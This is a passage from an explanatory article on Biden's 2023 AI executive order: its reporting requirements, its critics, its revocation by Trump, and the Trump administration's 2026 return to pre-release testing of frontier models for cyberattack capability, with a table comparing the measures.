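Reed later told Sidecar that the order was limited because an executive order cannot do things for which the president has no legal authority. He said this one "was never a heavy handed regulation". Reed was speaking after the order's revocation, when he had a reason to make it sound mild, and Biden had a reason to make it sound strong at the signing. The order's text supports Reed's description. The reports could still have given officials early warning of a dangerous model, which they had no other guaranteed way of getting.

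### Criticisms and replies

Cruz thought the order was far too broad. In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, he wrote that it let officials monitor every company "developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", and that it would discourage innovation and protect established firms. The first claim is wrong, since the reporting duty applied to dual-use foundation models and, at first, only to those above the computing thresholds. Small developers also fell below the general threshold, though more of them could have exceeded the lower one for biological models.

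Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered several of the same subjects, usually in a weaker form, but section 4 includes neither the power to hold back unsafe models nor the legal safe harbor that Alstott wanted for companies sharing safety problems.

Buchanan's general reply to such critics, in the CSIS interview, was that the administration had taken a "light touch" and that safety standards help a technology advance faster. He cited aviation and railroads, where trains sped up as accidents fell. He also said there had been no AI regulation, which went too far because the reports were compulsory. Railroads and aviation are heavily regulated, so his examples support safety rules better than they support voluntary standards.

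Others objected to the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also called it an overreach. Biden had compared his use of the act to wartime mobilization and the development of COVID vaccines. A requirement to file reports on commercial software does seem odd by comparison. But the order used the act to demand information rather than to direct production, and its stated purposes were national defense and protecting critical infrastructure. Matheny's original proposal was also a defense measure, meant to keep advanced AI away from hostile users.

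The opposite complaint, that the order was too weak, is easier to support from its text. A RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz quoted in criticizing RAND, warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Biden had said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act".

### What agencies had done by January 2025

In December 2024, six weeks before Biden left office, Buchanan told CSIS that agencies had completed "100 percent" of the order's deliverables on time. He was assessing his own team's work. He singled out one finished task, a national security memorandum on AI released that autumn. Under the order, the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's position, were in charge of preparing it.

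Buchanan also described the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that does not appear in section 4 of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine their models before release, and he said it had already done so with an OpenAI system released the previous Friday. This voluntary arrangement was the closest the administration came to the testing Biden had described at the signing.

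His "100 percent" can only have meant the tasks due by then. Under the order, the watermarking guidance was due by late December 2024, and the instructions for labeling the government's own content could come as late as June 2025, five months after Biden left office.

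## What happened to the order after Biden left office?

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Companies no longer had to report on their most powerful models, though agencies kept some of what they had built under the order. In 2026, Trump's administration began asking developers to let officials examine such models before release.

### The promise to repeal it

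Trump had been promising to cancel the order for more than a year. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would do so and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Fortune (2024) observed that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, but that the 2024 presidential election could be the first in which the candidates offered competing visions for it.

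The charge about innovation was weak, since the order mainly called for reports from developers of the most powerful models. The one about left-wing ideas was stronger, if it referred to the civil rights provisions. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on agencies' own use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a final rule that nondiscrimination requirements in health programs apply to AI.

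Adam Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". He had identified the order's main weakness, which was that Trump could end it with a signature.

### Biden's last speeches on AI

On January 13, 2025, in his final week in office, Biden gave a speech at the State Department about his foreign policy record and urged his successor to carry on his work on AI and climate change. Alabama Public Radio's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) called the choice of subjects "somewhat surprising". The next day he signed another executive order, on AI infrastructure. Trump left that order in place until July 23, 2025, according to the legal database CounselStack, so he did not reject all of Biden's AI policy at once.

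In his farewell address on January 15, Biden recalled President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a military-industrial complex and said he was equally concerned about a "tech industrial complex", CBS News reported. He complained of an avalanche of misinformation and of social media companies giving up on fact-checking. He said AI was the most consequential technology of the time, perhaps of all time.

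His list of dangers had hardly changed since 2023. *President Biden Uses Farewell Address to Warn of Rising Oligarchy* quotes him as saying that "unless safeguards are in place", AI could threaten people's rights, privacy and work, and the nation's defense. He again hoped it would help end cancer and said that people must govern. He also said that America, not China, had to lead the world in developing AI, according to California Insider. Trump gave the same goal as a reason for revoking the order. The clearest difference from the 2023 speeches was Biden's worry about the power of the technology industry, whose promises he had welcomed that year as a first step.

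Biden has since written a memoir, *Promise Me, America*, which was due out on November 17, 2026. In the first published excerpt, he laments that Trump reversed many of his policies, especially on climate change, according to the Associated Press' *Joe Biden, in White House memoir, says Trump should carry weight* (2026).

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked the order in a single line, the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document's opening statement attacks diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. The same list revoked the February 2023 order that had dealt with discriminatory algorithms, and the order that had set up the science council where Biden said AI "could be" dangerous. It also told the national security adviser to review every Biden-era national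 security memorandum, including the AI memorandum that Biden's order had called for.

The administration gave its reasons three days later, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) said that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and that AI had to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The first complaint overstates the control that a reporting requirement gave the government. The fact sheet also says that the January 23 order revoked Biden's, although the text of the January 23 order describes Biden's as already revoked.

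Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo the rules, guidance and contracts agencies have produced under it. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might stand in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and to grant exemptions in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies bought and used AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

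Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit, called the new order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation that Monday.

Trump's language grew stronger over time. In a December 2025 order on national AI policy, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The industry showed little sign of paralysis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models while Biden's order was in force, a period of less than 15 months.

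### What ended and what survived

The reporting duty ended. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models or ran computing clusters above the order's thresholds. The department had not finished the rule when Trump took office, and the revocation removed the instruction it was based on. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could use it to ask for the same information.

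In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break with regulation but kept the institute's work on testing. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Section 4 of Biden's order had covered many of the same risks.

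NIST's standards documents were voluntary from the start, and revoking the order did not withdraw them. In July 2024 NIST had published a guide to the risks of generative AI, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. That November it published a report on labeling and detecting AI-made content, the subject closest to Biden's worry about fakes. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST was to revise the general framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

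More of the rules for the government's own use of AI survived. Biden's two memos covered risk management, governance and purchasing, according to Government Technology. In April 2025 the budget office replaced them with memos M-25-21 and M-25-22, which put more weight on adopting AI quickly. But agencies still had to have chief AI officers and publish inventories of their AI systems. They also had to test "high-impact" systems before using them and assess their effects.

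Reed told Sidecar in the podcast interview that much of the order's work was still in effect. That is defensible if one counts tasks, since agencies had finished many of the order's assignments by January 2025 and the results remained after it was revoked. But the Trump administration kept them by choice and changed them as it liked. Reed also leaves out the reporting requirement, which was the order's strongest power over the companies and the part that critics and supporters had argued about most.

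### The return to testing

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model the company said was too dangerous to release to the public. Trump first backed away from a proposed executive order on AI safety that Mythos had partly inspired, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026).

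Reed commented on the change before Trump settled on a policy. "Now even the Trump White House wants AI tested before it ships," Reed (2026) wrote in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, published on May 21. He recalled that Vice President JD Vance had dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing" at a summit in Paris the year before. Reed used the reversal to argue that chatbots used by children deserved at least as much testing as their pajamas, and he did not mention Biden's order. He was also promoting Common Sense Media's new testing institute, which Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation had helped launch.

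Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials would also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would get early access so they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

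News accounts often shortened this to 30 days before release, but in the text the period ends when the model is released to partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Much of the rest of the order is about defending computers. It set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury Department, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it aimed to get better security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Its opening section praises Trump for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

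Cameron called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. She also described Biden's approach as voluntary, which overlooks the reports it required. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the new order created a framework for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

The government soon used compulsion anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework by then, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.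 In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

On September 13, Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed warnings about its speed on "negative forces" he did not identify, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said he did not want to give up America's edge over China. Sixteen days later, he and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

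On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027.

### How the new measures compare with Biden's order

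| Measure | What triggers it | What companies must hand over | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Dangerous abilities in a broadly capable model, with a computing threshold as the interim test | Training plans, security measures and safety test results | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | The NSA's finding that a model has advanced hacking abilities | Nothing, though developers can offer access to the model | No |
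| Export controls on Anthropic (June 2026) | A Commerce Department decision about particular models | No general duty to report | In practice, yes |
| Company accord (September 2026) | A company's decision to sign | Nothing by law, though six companies agreed to hire outside auditors | No |

The triggers are more alike than they look. Biden's officials used computing power as a stand-in for danger because it was easy to measure before anyone had tested a model. The order's underlying definition already covered models that could automate powerful cyberattacks, and the NSA's test measures that ability directly. The test is probably the better trigger, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is or whether officials apply it fairly.

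Biden's order required companies to describe their own tests. Trump's order provides for more access, since companies that join its 2026 framework let officials examine the model itself. Joining is voluntary on paper, but after what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary it is.

Neither executive order lets the government stop a release, so it used some other power against Anthropic. Its treatment of Anthropic comes closer to the proof of safety Biden promised at the signing than anything his order required.

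### Did events prove Biden right?

Supporters of Biden's order can point out that it identified AI-assisted hacking as a danger in 2023 and asked companies for test results on it. Within three years, the Trump administration, which had called the order dangerous, was setting up its own tests of AI models' hacking ability. It had also accepted the reasoning behind the order's reporting duty, that officials need to know what a powerful model can do before it becomes widely available.

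The other reading is that Trump's officials were reacting to different evidence and chose different tools. Biden acted on forecasts and early demonstrations, while they had a particular model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the June order in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity, and describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. The June order does not deal with bias, jobs or the labeling of AI-made content. Its section on crime covers only people who break into computers, so it would not apply to the voice-cloning fraudster in Biden's signing speech.

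Events support Biden's concern about cyberattacks better than they support his order as a whole. The order listed many dangers, which made it more likely that at least one would become urgent, and the 2026 measures provide little evidence about the others. No one can know whether the reporting duty would have given officials earlier warning of a model like Mythos, because Trump ended it before the Commerce Department issued a final rule.
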